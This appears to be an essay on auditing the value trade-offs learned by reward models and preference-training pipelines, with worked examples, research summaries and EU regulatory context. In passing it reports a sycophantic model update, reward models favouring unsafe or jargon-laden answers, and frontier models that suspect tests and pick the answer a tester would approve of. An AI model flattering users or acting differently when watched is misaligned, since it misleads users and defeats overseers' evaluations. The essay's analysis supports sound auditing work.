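An auditor can label the values in preference data before training. *Value Imprint* (2024) classified the values in such datasets and found that information seeking and knowledge were common, while prosocial and democratic values were rare. A rare value doesn't necessarily have a low weight, but a reward model has few examples from which to learn what that weight should be.

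Labelling requires a list of features, and whoever draws up the list may leave out the important ones. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data supply the list:

1. Convert both responses in each pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that describes each difference as a combination of a few features from a list it learns. Here the list had 32 features, and about four applied to each pair.
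3. Show a language model pairs in which a feature is strong, and have it describe what distinguishes the responses.
4. Regress people's choices on the features, while controlling for the difference in length.

They ran this on seven datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. The table shows how many percentage points some of the features changed a response's chance of winning by. LMArena is a website where users compare chatbots, and HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset described above.

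| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

The datasets contradict each other on refusals and on tone, so a developer who pools them sets exchange rates by choosing the proportions.

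Movva and colleagues confirmed the refusal result with a direct test. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. The swaps raised accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 from 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other sections hardly changed, so those 1,000 labels had largely determined how the reward model treated refusals.

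The sustainability result is harder to interpret. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they disliked sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any response that mentions the environment. An auditor can use the regression to identify what the model might learn, but has to read the pairs to find out what the annotators meant.

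The features predicted choices with a score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They achieved roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. Movva and colleagues expect that embeddings fail to capture whether an answer is correct, which would prevent the method from estimating how people trade accuracy against anything else. No method can recover a preference from pairs in which the relevant feature never differs.

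*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) produces written principles, which are easier to read. It prompts a language model to derive them from the pairs, then has AI annotators evaluate them. But a principle such as "prefer concise answers" doesn't specify how much accuracy a shorter answer is worth. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, which found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. The written principles also did not include LMArena's preference for unsafe answers.

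The same kind of analysis works on benchmarks. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for text features that separate chosen from rejected responses in RewardBench 2. In the safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 for being the chosen response. In the factuality section, Markdown headers were among the strongest signals. A developer who tunes reward weights to a benchmark, as NVIDIA did with the original RewardBench, may import preferences like these along with the intended ones.

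### Changing one attribute at a time

Comparing existing responses can make one attribute's effect look like another's. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a dataset in which negative responses also contain more typos. The difference in average score between positive and negative responses then includes the effect of typos, so it could be large even if the reward model ignored tone.

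RATE prompts a language model to rewrite each response and change only the chosen attribute, but the model also tends to correct typos and tidy the formatting. RATE therefore has the model rewrite the result to change the attribute back, and compares the two rewrites. Both have had the same tidying, so its effect cancels out.

In an invented example, an auditor wants to know how a reward model trades accuracy against caution in medical answers. The auditor starts from a correct answer without a warning, which scores 1.0, and tests two changes. Tidying is worth 0.4 points.

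| Change | Original | First rewrite | Rewritten back | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a warning | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Add a factual error | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A warning seems to more than make up for a factual error when the auditor uses only one rewrite, but it makes up for half an error when the auditor uses two. The auditor can check this trade-off by adding both a warning and a factual error to the same answer. If the effects add up, that answer should score 1.4 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.8. Any other score means that the value of a warning depends on whether the answer is correct.

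Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of everything else. The first condition can easily fail, because adding a warning makes a response longer and removing it makes the response shorter, so the measured effect of a warning includes the effect of its length. The measured effect can also depend on the starting point, since making a helpful response unhelpful may change the score by a different amount than making an unhelpful one helpful.

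In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used such rewrites to test four reward models on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. They compared the models' preferences with the majority view of three people per pair. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average, with rates over 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people mostly did too, so a strong preference is not necessarily a mistake.

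To measure the weight a reward model gives an attribute, an auditor needs the average difference in score between versions with and without it, as well as a count of how often the model prefers each version. The count alone is a poor measure of the weight. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. The best-fitting reward difference is ln(54.4/45.6), or about 0.18. A reward model that learned exactly this small bonus would still prefer the response with jargon in every pair that differed in nothing else.

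This objection doesn't explain the whole result. Across the rewritten pairs, the five attributes had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model, so the reward model tended to favor attributes that people slightly disfavored. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the version with more of the attribute was the rejected one. This reduced the disagreement only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

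*BiasReducer* (2026) avoids retraining by adjusting the last step of the reward model's calculation, and decides for each new dataset which attributes to correct. This choice also sets weights, since some people want longer answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases that nobody has thought to list. It generates possible explanations for the scores of 50 response pairs and filters them with counterfactual tests, which left six candidate biases in one reward model.

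Regressions and rewrites usually summarize each attribute's effect as an average, which may fit few real responses. Suppose the score is helpfulness × safety, the rule OpenAI used for GPT-5, and both marks vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. A linear regression then gives each a coefficient of 0.5, suggesting that they trade one for one. But when helpfulness is 0.9 and safety is 0.5, a small gain in safety is worth 1.8 times an equal gain in helpfulness. When helpfulness is 0.3 and safety is 0.9, it is worth only a third of an equal gain in helpfulness. An auditor should therefore estimate exchange rates separately for different kinds of prompts, especially those on which the values conflict.

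### Reading features inside the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model with visible weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of a Llama 3 model halfway through its layers, and made the reward a weighted sum of the resulting features:

reward = Σ w_i × z_i

Here z_i is the strength of feature i in a response and w_i is its weight, which the model learns from ordinary preference pairs. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any response. GPT-4o described the features based on texts that activated them.

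| GPT-4o's description | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

As with the stated weights of a composite index, these numbers alone don't show that calculations count for more than ethics, because a feature's influence also depends on how strongly and how often it is active. The feature descriptions are also rough. One of the texts that activated "ethical considerations" was a stock closing line inviting further questions, so part of the weight on ethics may be a weight on polite endings.

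Changing a feature's weight is a better test of what the feature does. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while scores for everything else hardly changed. The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy either, since the model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 acting as a judge. But developers have to build a reward model this way from the start, so the method doesn't help with existing models.

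Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used similar features to find out what preference training rewards in a policy. They froze two Gemma 2 models and used UltraFeedback's preference pairs to train a small add-on that could only strengthen or weaken features. They then cancelled the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time and measured how much the fit to the preferences worsened.

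| Model | Loss with all changes | Without changes to ethics, safety and honesty features | Without changes to style features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| 9 billion parameters | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

In both models, formatting and punctuation did more to satisfy the preference data than ethics, safety and honesty did. It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary training, which evidently changed the model in different ways than the add-on did. The add-on reduced the larger model's score on a school mathematics test from 75.7% to zero, while ordinary training with the same preference method raised it to 77.8%.

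### Tracing a preference to training pairs

An auditor who finds an unwanted exchange rate will want to know which data caused it. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on a validation set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence of pair i = −g_val · H⁻¹ · g_i

Here g_val and g_i are the gradients of the loss on the validation set and on pair i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative result means the pair helps lower the reward model's loss on the validation set.

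*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies influence functions to reward models and stresses that the choice of validation set determines what the results mean. To study how a reward model weighs caution against helpfulness, an auditor could write validation pairs in which a cautious answer beats a more helpful one. The training pairs with the largest influence, positive or negative, would be those that most affected that weighting.

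The main obstacle is computation, because H has a row and a column for every parameter. Researchers use approximations, and some also shrink the data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cut a dataset of summaries to about 8,500 pairs by excluding those with long summaries, and removed the original posts. A reward model can't assess a summary's accuracy without the post, so the influence scores from this experiment are almost useless for measuring how accuracy trades against style.

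### Values inherited from the base model

Tracing a reward model's scores to preference pairs misses any values the model had before it was trained on those pairs. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the language model's values carry over to the reward model.

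They gave reward models prompts that call for a one-word value judgment, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had the models score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. They then checked the rankings of words from two lists used in psychology. "Agency" words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

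Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the prompts, the models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than the models built on Google's Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. Earlier work had found the same contrast between two reward models from one developer that were trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its highest to variations of "Love". The original Llama and Gemma models show the same difference in the probabilities they assign to agency and communion words.

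To rule out other causes, the team trained its own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Mostly closing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on fewer. Even 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and those built on Llama or Gemma.

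Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

One-word answers are a narrow test, because a reward model that scores the word "freedom" above "love" may not favour independence over family in a long answer about caring for a parent. Christian and colleagues cite earlier results that show similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but call those results preliminary. The experiments do show that two developers who use the same preference data and settings can end up with reward models that trade values off at different rates.

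If the policy and the reward model start from the same base model, the values they inherit from it influence the trained policy through both its starting probabilities and the reward. Lowering the KL coefficient gives the starting probabilities less influence and the reward more.

### From the reward model to the policy

Even a perfect measurement of the reward model would not give the policy's trade-offs, which also depend on the KL coefficient, the length of training and which responses the policy tends to write. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on widely used preference datasets barely changed a model's values, because the chosen and rejected responses expressed similar values. A reward model may thus weight one value much more heavily than another with little effect on the policy, because the responses it scores during training rarely differ in those values.

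An auditor therefore has to measure the policy as well. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) is an open-source toolkit that measures personality traits in feedback datasets and finished models, so an auditor can check whether a trait encouraged by the data appears in the model. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains probes, which are simple predictors, to estimate from the policy's internal activity what feedback an output would have received, and compares the estimates with the actual feedback.

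Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, estimated weights from choices alone. They borrowed a model of polite speech from psychology. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the language model has to pick one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The psychological model assumes that

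P(remark) is proportional to e^(α × U)

U = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Informativeness is how well the listener can work out the true rating from the remark, and kindness is how high a rating the remark suggests. Impression is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be known for. α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. The researchers counted how often a language model chose each remark at each rating, then used Bayesian inference to find the weights that best explained the counts.

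The researchers tracked these weights through training for two base models, Qwen and Llama, each with two preference datasets and two training methods. Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasizes following instructions and truthfulness, put more weight on informativeness than training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. But the weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the weight on informativeness stayed higher in Qwen than in Llama with every dataset and method. This agrees with the evidence on inherited values in reward models, which comes from a completely different kind of measurement.

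The psychological model measures informativeness as a log probability and kindness in stars, so equal weights don't mean equal importance. It also includes only three goals, so if a language model has a fourth, the fit will attribute its effects to the other three. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that such models cover narrow situations and don't easily extend to open-ended conversation.

The weights also shift with the instructions. When the researchers told commercial models to make someone feel good, the balance the models conveyed moved sharply towards kindness, and changing the goal affected the models much more than it affects people. An estimate therefore applies to a model under a particular prompt, so an auditor should test with the system prompt that real users get.

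Frontier models now often suspect that they are being tested, and a multiple-choice question about a cake with a star rating looks like a test. A model that suspects this may pick the remark it expects the tester to approve of, and the fitted weights would then describe how it behaves when it suspects a test. Ordinary conversations are less likely to raise suspicion, but an auditor working from records of them can't vary one value while holding the others fixed, so the problem of correlated features returns.

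## An audit procedure for reward pipelines

Measuring a reward model's exchange rates doesn't show an auditor which of the developer's choices produced them, or whether anyone would defend them. The five steps below are a proposed way to find out. Index builders and machine learning researchers have tested most of the parts separately, but the procedure as a whole is new and untested.

1. Record every filter, cut-off, scale and coefficient, with its value, the alternatives tried, the reason for the choice and the person who made it.
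2. Translate each choice into an exchange rate or an effective weight.
3. Justify the result against a written statement of how the model should behave or, where the statement gives no answer, through a public process.
4. Vary the choices together, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes and which choices change it.
5. Publish the ranges, and repeat the audit after each change to the pipeline.

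The first three steps take people's time but little computing. The fourth can take many training runs, and the computing they need is the main practical obstacle.

### Recording choices that nobody noticed

Developers can record only the choices they notice making. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, point out that developers make some choices after comparing options and others out of habit, such as taking the logarithm of incomes. Developers make still other choices without realizing it.

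Even careful records cover some choices better than others. Wang and colleagues list the five learning rates they tried for each of their HelpSteer2 reward models. They also dropped samples on which annotators differed by more than 2 points. They report this threshold, the reason for the filter and the share of samples removed, but list no other thresholds, even though the filter has more influence than the learning rate on whose preferences count.

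An invented entry for a stricter filter might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Which preference pairs to keep |
| Value | Only pairs on which all three annotators agree |
| Alternatives tried | Majority of three; every label |
| Reason | The reward model predicts new labels better (78% instead of 71%) |
| Effect on the data | Removes 45% of all pairs and 70% of pairs about borderline requests |
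| Decided by | Head of data, 3 March 2026, without review |

An auditor can see two problems before running any test. If the new labels went through the same filter, the improvement proves little, because pairs that everyone agrees on are easier to predict. The filter also removed most of the evidence about borderline requests, where helpfulness and caution conflict.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a template for documenting what a system optimizes. It has fields for the system's owner, the person who filled in the report, the period when the reward is in use, and the goal. Developers also have to justify their approach against alternatives such as hand-designed rules. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes using these reports both before and after deployment, alongside the documents developers already write about datasets and finished models. A pipeline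 with several rewards and filters would need a separate entry for each reward and filter.

AI agents could draft much of the record by searching code and settings files, but experts would have to check it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, and the researchers used an agent to help look for information on six of the companies. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, but it missed information they had found on eight. For indicators about data, computing and training methods, it found almost nothing extra and missed up to eight. The agent ran on Claude 4, and current models would probably do better.

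### Translating the choices and justifying them

Each kind of choice has its own translation. The examples in the table are the ones worked out earlier.

| Choice | Translation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter | Change in the reward difference between two traits | If only unanimous pairs count, a 70/30 preference becomes 93/7 and the difference triples |
| Coefficients and units | Ratio of the stated weights, with units | With accuracy as a percentage, a point of brevity offsets one percentage point of accuracy |
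| Separate normalization | Stated weight divided by standard deviation | A point of accuracy offsets six points of brevity |
| Safety cut-off t | (1 − t)/t, if the score is calibrated | At 0.15, a false alarm counts as 5.7 times as bad as a miss |
| KL coefficient β | Odds multiplied by e^(reward difference/β) | At 0.1, a 60/40 preference becomes 98/2 |

Developers can also compute some warning signs during training. Olaleye and colleagues propose logging an index that shows whether their correction for correlated rewards has turned any weight negative. The index is 0 if no weight is negative, and otherwise it is the size of the most negative weight relative to the largest positive one. In their mathematics experiment, where the model unlearned the required format over 500 steps, the index was already about 0.7 at step 10, so an automatic alert could have stopped the run early.

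In the tool-calling experiments, overlap between the rewards accounted for 34% of the variance in the sum of normalized rewards with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. So as a developer adds correlated rewards, the stated weight of each one becomes a poorer guide to its influence.

The third step is possible because people without technical training can accept or reject a statement such as "a false alarm counts as 5.7 times as bad as a miss". Many developers already publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and the statement can be checked against these. In the transparency index, companies scored an average of 67% on the indicators about how their models should behave, compared with 31% for how they acquire training data and 15% for what the data contain.

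To check a reward model against such a statement, the developer can write pairs of responses in which two values conflict. People who haven't seen the reward scores then decide which response fits the statement better. Suppose the statement requires the model to answer questions about medication doses and add a warning, and the developer writes 200 pairs that each contain such an answer and a refusal. If the reward model scores the refusal higher in 60 pairs, it contradicts the statement 30% of the time. The developer can then make the requests gradually riskier, note where refusals start to score higher, and check whether the statement supports refusing at that point.

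Written statements rarely specify how much of one value to give up for another. When they don't, the developer can ask a panel of users or members of the public to judge the same pairs, using the trade-off method that Munda and Nardo recommend to index builders. A higher benchmark score is enough justification only if the developer is also willing to defend the trade-offs in the benchmark.

### Varying the choices together

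Suppose a developer is unsure about three choices with two options each. The agreement filter can be loose or strict, the safety cut-off low or high, and the KL coefficient low or high. The developer trains a model with each of the eight combinations and measures the share of borderline requests that it refuses. (The figures are invented.)

| Agreement filter | Safety cut-off | Refusals, low KL coefficient | Refusals, high KL coefficient |
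|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Low | 20% | 22% |
| Loose | High | 24% | 26% |
| Strict | Low | 28% | 30% |
| Strict | High | 36% | 38% |

The average is 28% and the variance is 36. Refusals average 23% with the loose filter and 33% with the strict one. Both are 5 points from the overall average, so the filter contributes 5² = 25 to the variance. The same calculation gives the other shares:

| Source | Averages | Variance | Share |
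|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter | 23% and 33% | 25 | 69% |
| Safety cut-off | 25% and 31% | 9 | 25% |
| KL coefficient | 27% and 29% | 1 | 3% |
| Interaction of filter and cut-off | | 1 | 3% |

An auditor would want the developer to justify the agreement filter first, because it looks like data cleaning but changes refusals more than the safety cut-off does. The auditor would also want the filter and cut-off reviewed together, because raising the cut-off adds 4 points with the loose filter and 8 with the strict one. A developer who started from 20% and tested each change alone would find increases of 8, 4 and 2 points and expect all three together to give 34%, but the actual figure is 38%.

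The KL coefficient hardly affects refusals, so the developer could set it for training stability, unless it matters for something else, such as variety.

The results are most useful when compared with the written statement. If the statement caps refusals of borderline requests at 25%, three of the eight versions comply, and all three use the loose filter. If a developer kept the strict filter and lowered the safety cut-off, the model would still refuse at least 28% of these requests.

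If each figure comes from 1,000 requests, its standard error is about 1.4 points, so chance could easily produce a difference as small as 2 points between two models. Averaging over four models on each side of the comparison reduces the standard error of the difference to about 1 point, so the effect of the KL coefficient is only just distinguishable from zero. Two training runs with identical settings can also differ, so the developer should repeat the training run for at least one combination of settings.

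The test covers only behaviour the developer measures. A joint test of the changes in the sycophantic GPT-4o update might have exposed the problem, but only if OpenAI had measured sycophancy.

### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists introduced multiverse analysis, a joint test of data-processing choices, in response to doubts about whether their field's findings could be reproduced. It checks whether a result holds under all the plausible ways of preparing the data. Simson and colleagues adapted it to machine learning.

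They studied a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They varied nine design choices, including the type of model, whether to group ages into bands, and the cut-off for a positive prediction, and every combination together made 61,440 models. For each model, they compared racial groups on two rates: the share of insured people it correctly identified and the share of uninsured people it wrongly counted as insured. They measured fairness as the largest difference between groups on either rate, from 0 (equal treatment) to 1.

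The measure ranged from 0 to 1 across the models and had a correlation of only 0.15 with a standard measure of predictive performance. A developer could therefore have chosen a much fairer model without giving up much performance. A variance decomposition showed which choices mattered:

| Source | Share of the variance in fairness |
|---|---|
| How to split the data into training and test sets | 37.5% |
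| Interaction of the split and the cut-off | 31.3% |
| Cut-off | 8.1% |
| Any other choice or interaction | Under 1% each |

The way the data is split interacts strongly with the cut-off in its effect on fairness, though few developers would think of splitting as a decision about fairness. Predicting that only the lowest-scoring 10% lack insurance gave the fairest models on average under three of the four splitting methods, and the least fair under the fourth.

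The full range from 0 to 1 probably exaggerates the problem because the measure compares every pair of racial groups, and the smallest makes up about 0.01% of the data. A handful of people can therefore produce a rate of 0% or 100% in that group. However, Simson and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the whole analysis with five different random seeds.

They advise against simply picking the fairest and most accurate model from the list. A developer who did that with a reward pipeline might choose a version that happened to do well on the test, without learning why.

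### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Small prediction models are cheap enough to train thousands of times, but language models aren't. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it spent about $2 million on post-training and related experiments for its 8-billion-parameter Granite model. If one post-training run cost a tenth of that, the eight runs in the example would cost $1.6 million. Testing every combination of ten choices with two options each would take 1,024 runs.

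A developer can save money by running only some of the combinations. In the example, four well-chosen runs, those with results of 22%, 24%, 28% and 38%, give the correct effects for the filter and the cut-off, 10 and 6 points. But they give 4 points instead of 2 for the KL coefficient, because four runs can't separate its effect from the interaction of the other two choices. When Simson and colleagues analysed random samples of 1% of their models, the estimated importances had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The ranking of minor choices was much less reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Even 1% of their models is 614, so developers of large models also need substitutes for full retraining. Most of the evidence on how well these substitutes predict its results is indirect.

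Rescoring takes the least compute. The developer saves each component's score for a fixed set of responses and recomputes the totals with different coefficients, units and cut-offs. To test a filter, the developer also has to refit the reward model, which usually takes far less compute than training the policy. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments, the spreads of the original model's scores correctly predicted which reward would gain. In the English-to-Chinese task, rescoring would probably also have shown that the reward favoured outputs in the wrong language, but not that most outputs would be in the wrong language after training.

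The developer can go further with best-of-n sampling, picking the highest-scoring of n responses under each version of the reward and measuring how the selected responses behave, such as how often they refuse. This approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, so it probably understates how much variety real training loses. It can also miss rare behaviour that training could reinforce step by step. If the starting model does something in one response out of 1,000, only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain an example.

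Small proxy models seem to predict the direction of an effect better than its size. In the translation experiments, larger models lost less accuracy or none, and in Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, effective weights differed greatly with model size. The proxy should also come from the same model family as the full-sized model, because reward models inherit values from their base models.

The developer could also train one model at each end of a setting's range and average their parameters to estimate the models in between. This makes most sense for numerical settings such as coefficients. Shi and colleagues' comparison of ways to combine models suggests that an averaged model will usually earn less reward than a retrained one.

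Whichever substitute for full retraining developers use, they should measure behaviour as well as reward, since Olaleye and colleagues' gains in training reward didn't carry over to accuracy on new prompts. A sensible order is to rescore responses under many versions of the pipeline, then apply best-of-n to the choices that matter most, and finally retrain fully with two or three versions. These should include at least one combination of settings for which rescoring or best-of-n predicts an extreme result, to test that prediction.

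### What European law asks, and who sees the answers

The EU AI Act already requires part of the first step. Under its *Annex XI*, developers of general-purpose models have to document the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, "what the model is designed to optimise for", the relevance of the different parameters, and how they selected and filtered the data. For models that pose systemic risks, they also have to describe alignment and fine-tuning in detail where applicable.

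Developers can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The table shows the items on its *Model Documentation Form* that matter most for a reward pipeline.

| Item | Suggested length | Authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process, including what the model is designed to optimize for | 400 words | On request | No |
| How and why the developer made key design choices | 200 words | On request | No |
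| How the developer obtained, selected and annotated data | 300 words | On request | No |
| Data cleaning and filtering | 300 words | On request | Yes |

For a pipeline with 20 important choices, the form's "how and why" section would leave ten words to explain each one. The form's sample answer about the training process describes post-training on human preferences "to align the model with human values" and make it more useful. A developer could give that answer regardless of which trade-offs its model had learned.

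The Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter* only encourages developers to publish this information, so the public sees it only if they choose to. The chapter does require companies that sign to update the documentation after relevant changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. An authority could then trace when a filter or coefficient changed, provided the developer recorded it.

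According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the law also exempts developers from preparing this documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses systemic risks. This leaves a gap, because outsiders can test a model with published weights but can't see from them which preference data its developer discarded.

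The rules for high-risk AI systems come closer to the second step. The European Commission's *Annex 4* page includes "decisions about any possible trade-off" in what developers must document, but only for trade-offs in how they meet the law's own requirements. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

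Enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The code also lets the office request additional information it needs for its work, so it could use such requests to ask for exchange rates as well as descriptions.

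### What developers publish voluntarily

Companies scored an average of 41 out of 100 in the latest transparency index, down from 58 a year earlier. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter. About half of the companies disclose their training stages and what each stage optimizes, and seven of 13 disclose which abilities they targeted in post-training. Only IBM publishes code that lets outsiders train the model.

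None of the index's 100 indicators covers reward weights, cut-offs or penalty coefficients, so a company could score full marks without revealing any of them. The indicators are weighted equally, so computing, with nine, counts three times as much as training methods, with three. Adding a few indicators on reward design would give companies a reason to disclose their reward design.

Full disclosure is technically possible. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code. The Allen Institute for AI has done the same with its OLMo 3 models. Outsiders can change a filter in such a pipeline and retrain the model, just as they can recalculate a composite index when its builder publishes everything. But these releases are exceptions. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla checked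 came with the full data recipe.

ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* recommends machine-readable documentation, which makes it easier to compare developers and harder for them to appear transparent without revealing much. For a reward pipeline, this documentation could be a file with one line per choice, updated whenever the settings change. The developer could rescore a standard set of responses after every change and run the full joint test only for major releases or a new base model.

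### Objections

Developers may worry that a full record would reveal their methods to rivals. They can reduce this risk by publishing the translations and ranges and showing the underlying settings only to an auditor or regulator. A rival can't rebuild the filter from knowing that refusals ranged from 20% to 38% across eight versions. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, so a company can be open and still do business. But IBM mainly serves other companies, and the enterprise-focused companies in the index are generally more open, so its example may not persuade developers who compete for the most capable model. Confidential review also requires the public to trust the reviewer.

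Developers could also game the audit. Simson and colleagues kept each model the same and changed only how they evaluated it, such as by testing on a single county or merging all minority groups into one. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness measure varied by at least 0.9 across 28 ways of evaluating them. Some of that spread again reflects tiny groups, but a developer who picks the evaluation after seeing the results can make almost any pipeline look good. The developer should therefore commit to the choices, ranges and measures before the test, let critics propose some of them, and have outsiders hold some of the test prompts.

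The percentages can look more precise than they are. In the worked example, the filter accounts for 69% of the variance because the developer compared a very loose filter with a very strict one. If the strict filter had been only half as far from the loose one, and the effects had shrunk in proportion, the filter and the cut-off would have accounted for 45% each. An audit report should therefore list the options tested and the effects in points alongside every percentage.

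The hardest objection to answer is that people don't agree on the right weighting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy, that gains in privacy can reduce fairness, and that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs. The audit doesn't supply one, so in the third step someone still has to decide how often a model should refuse borderline requests, and people with different values will decide differently.

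Some of the failures described earlier don't depend on that disagreement. Hardly anyone would defend a reward that favours English sentences in a Japanese translation task, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update once it saw the results. An audit should be able to catch mistakes like these. For borderline requests, an audit can show how much the answer depends on each choice and record who made that choice, but the developer has to be willing to change the pipeline when the people affected disagree.
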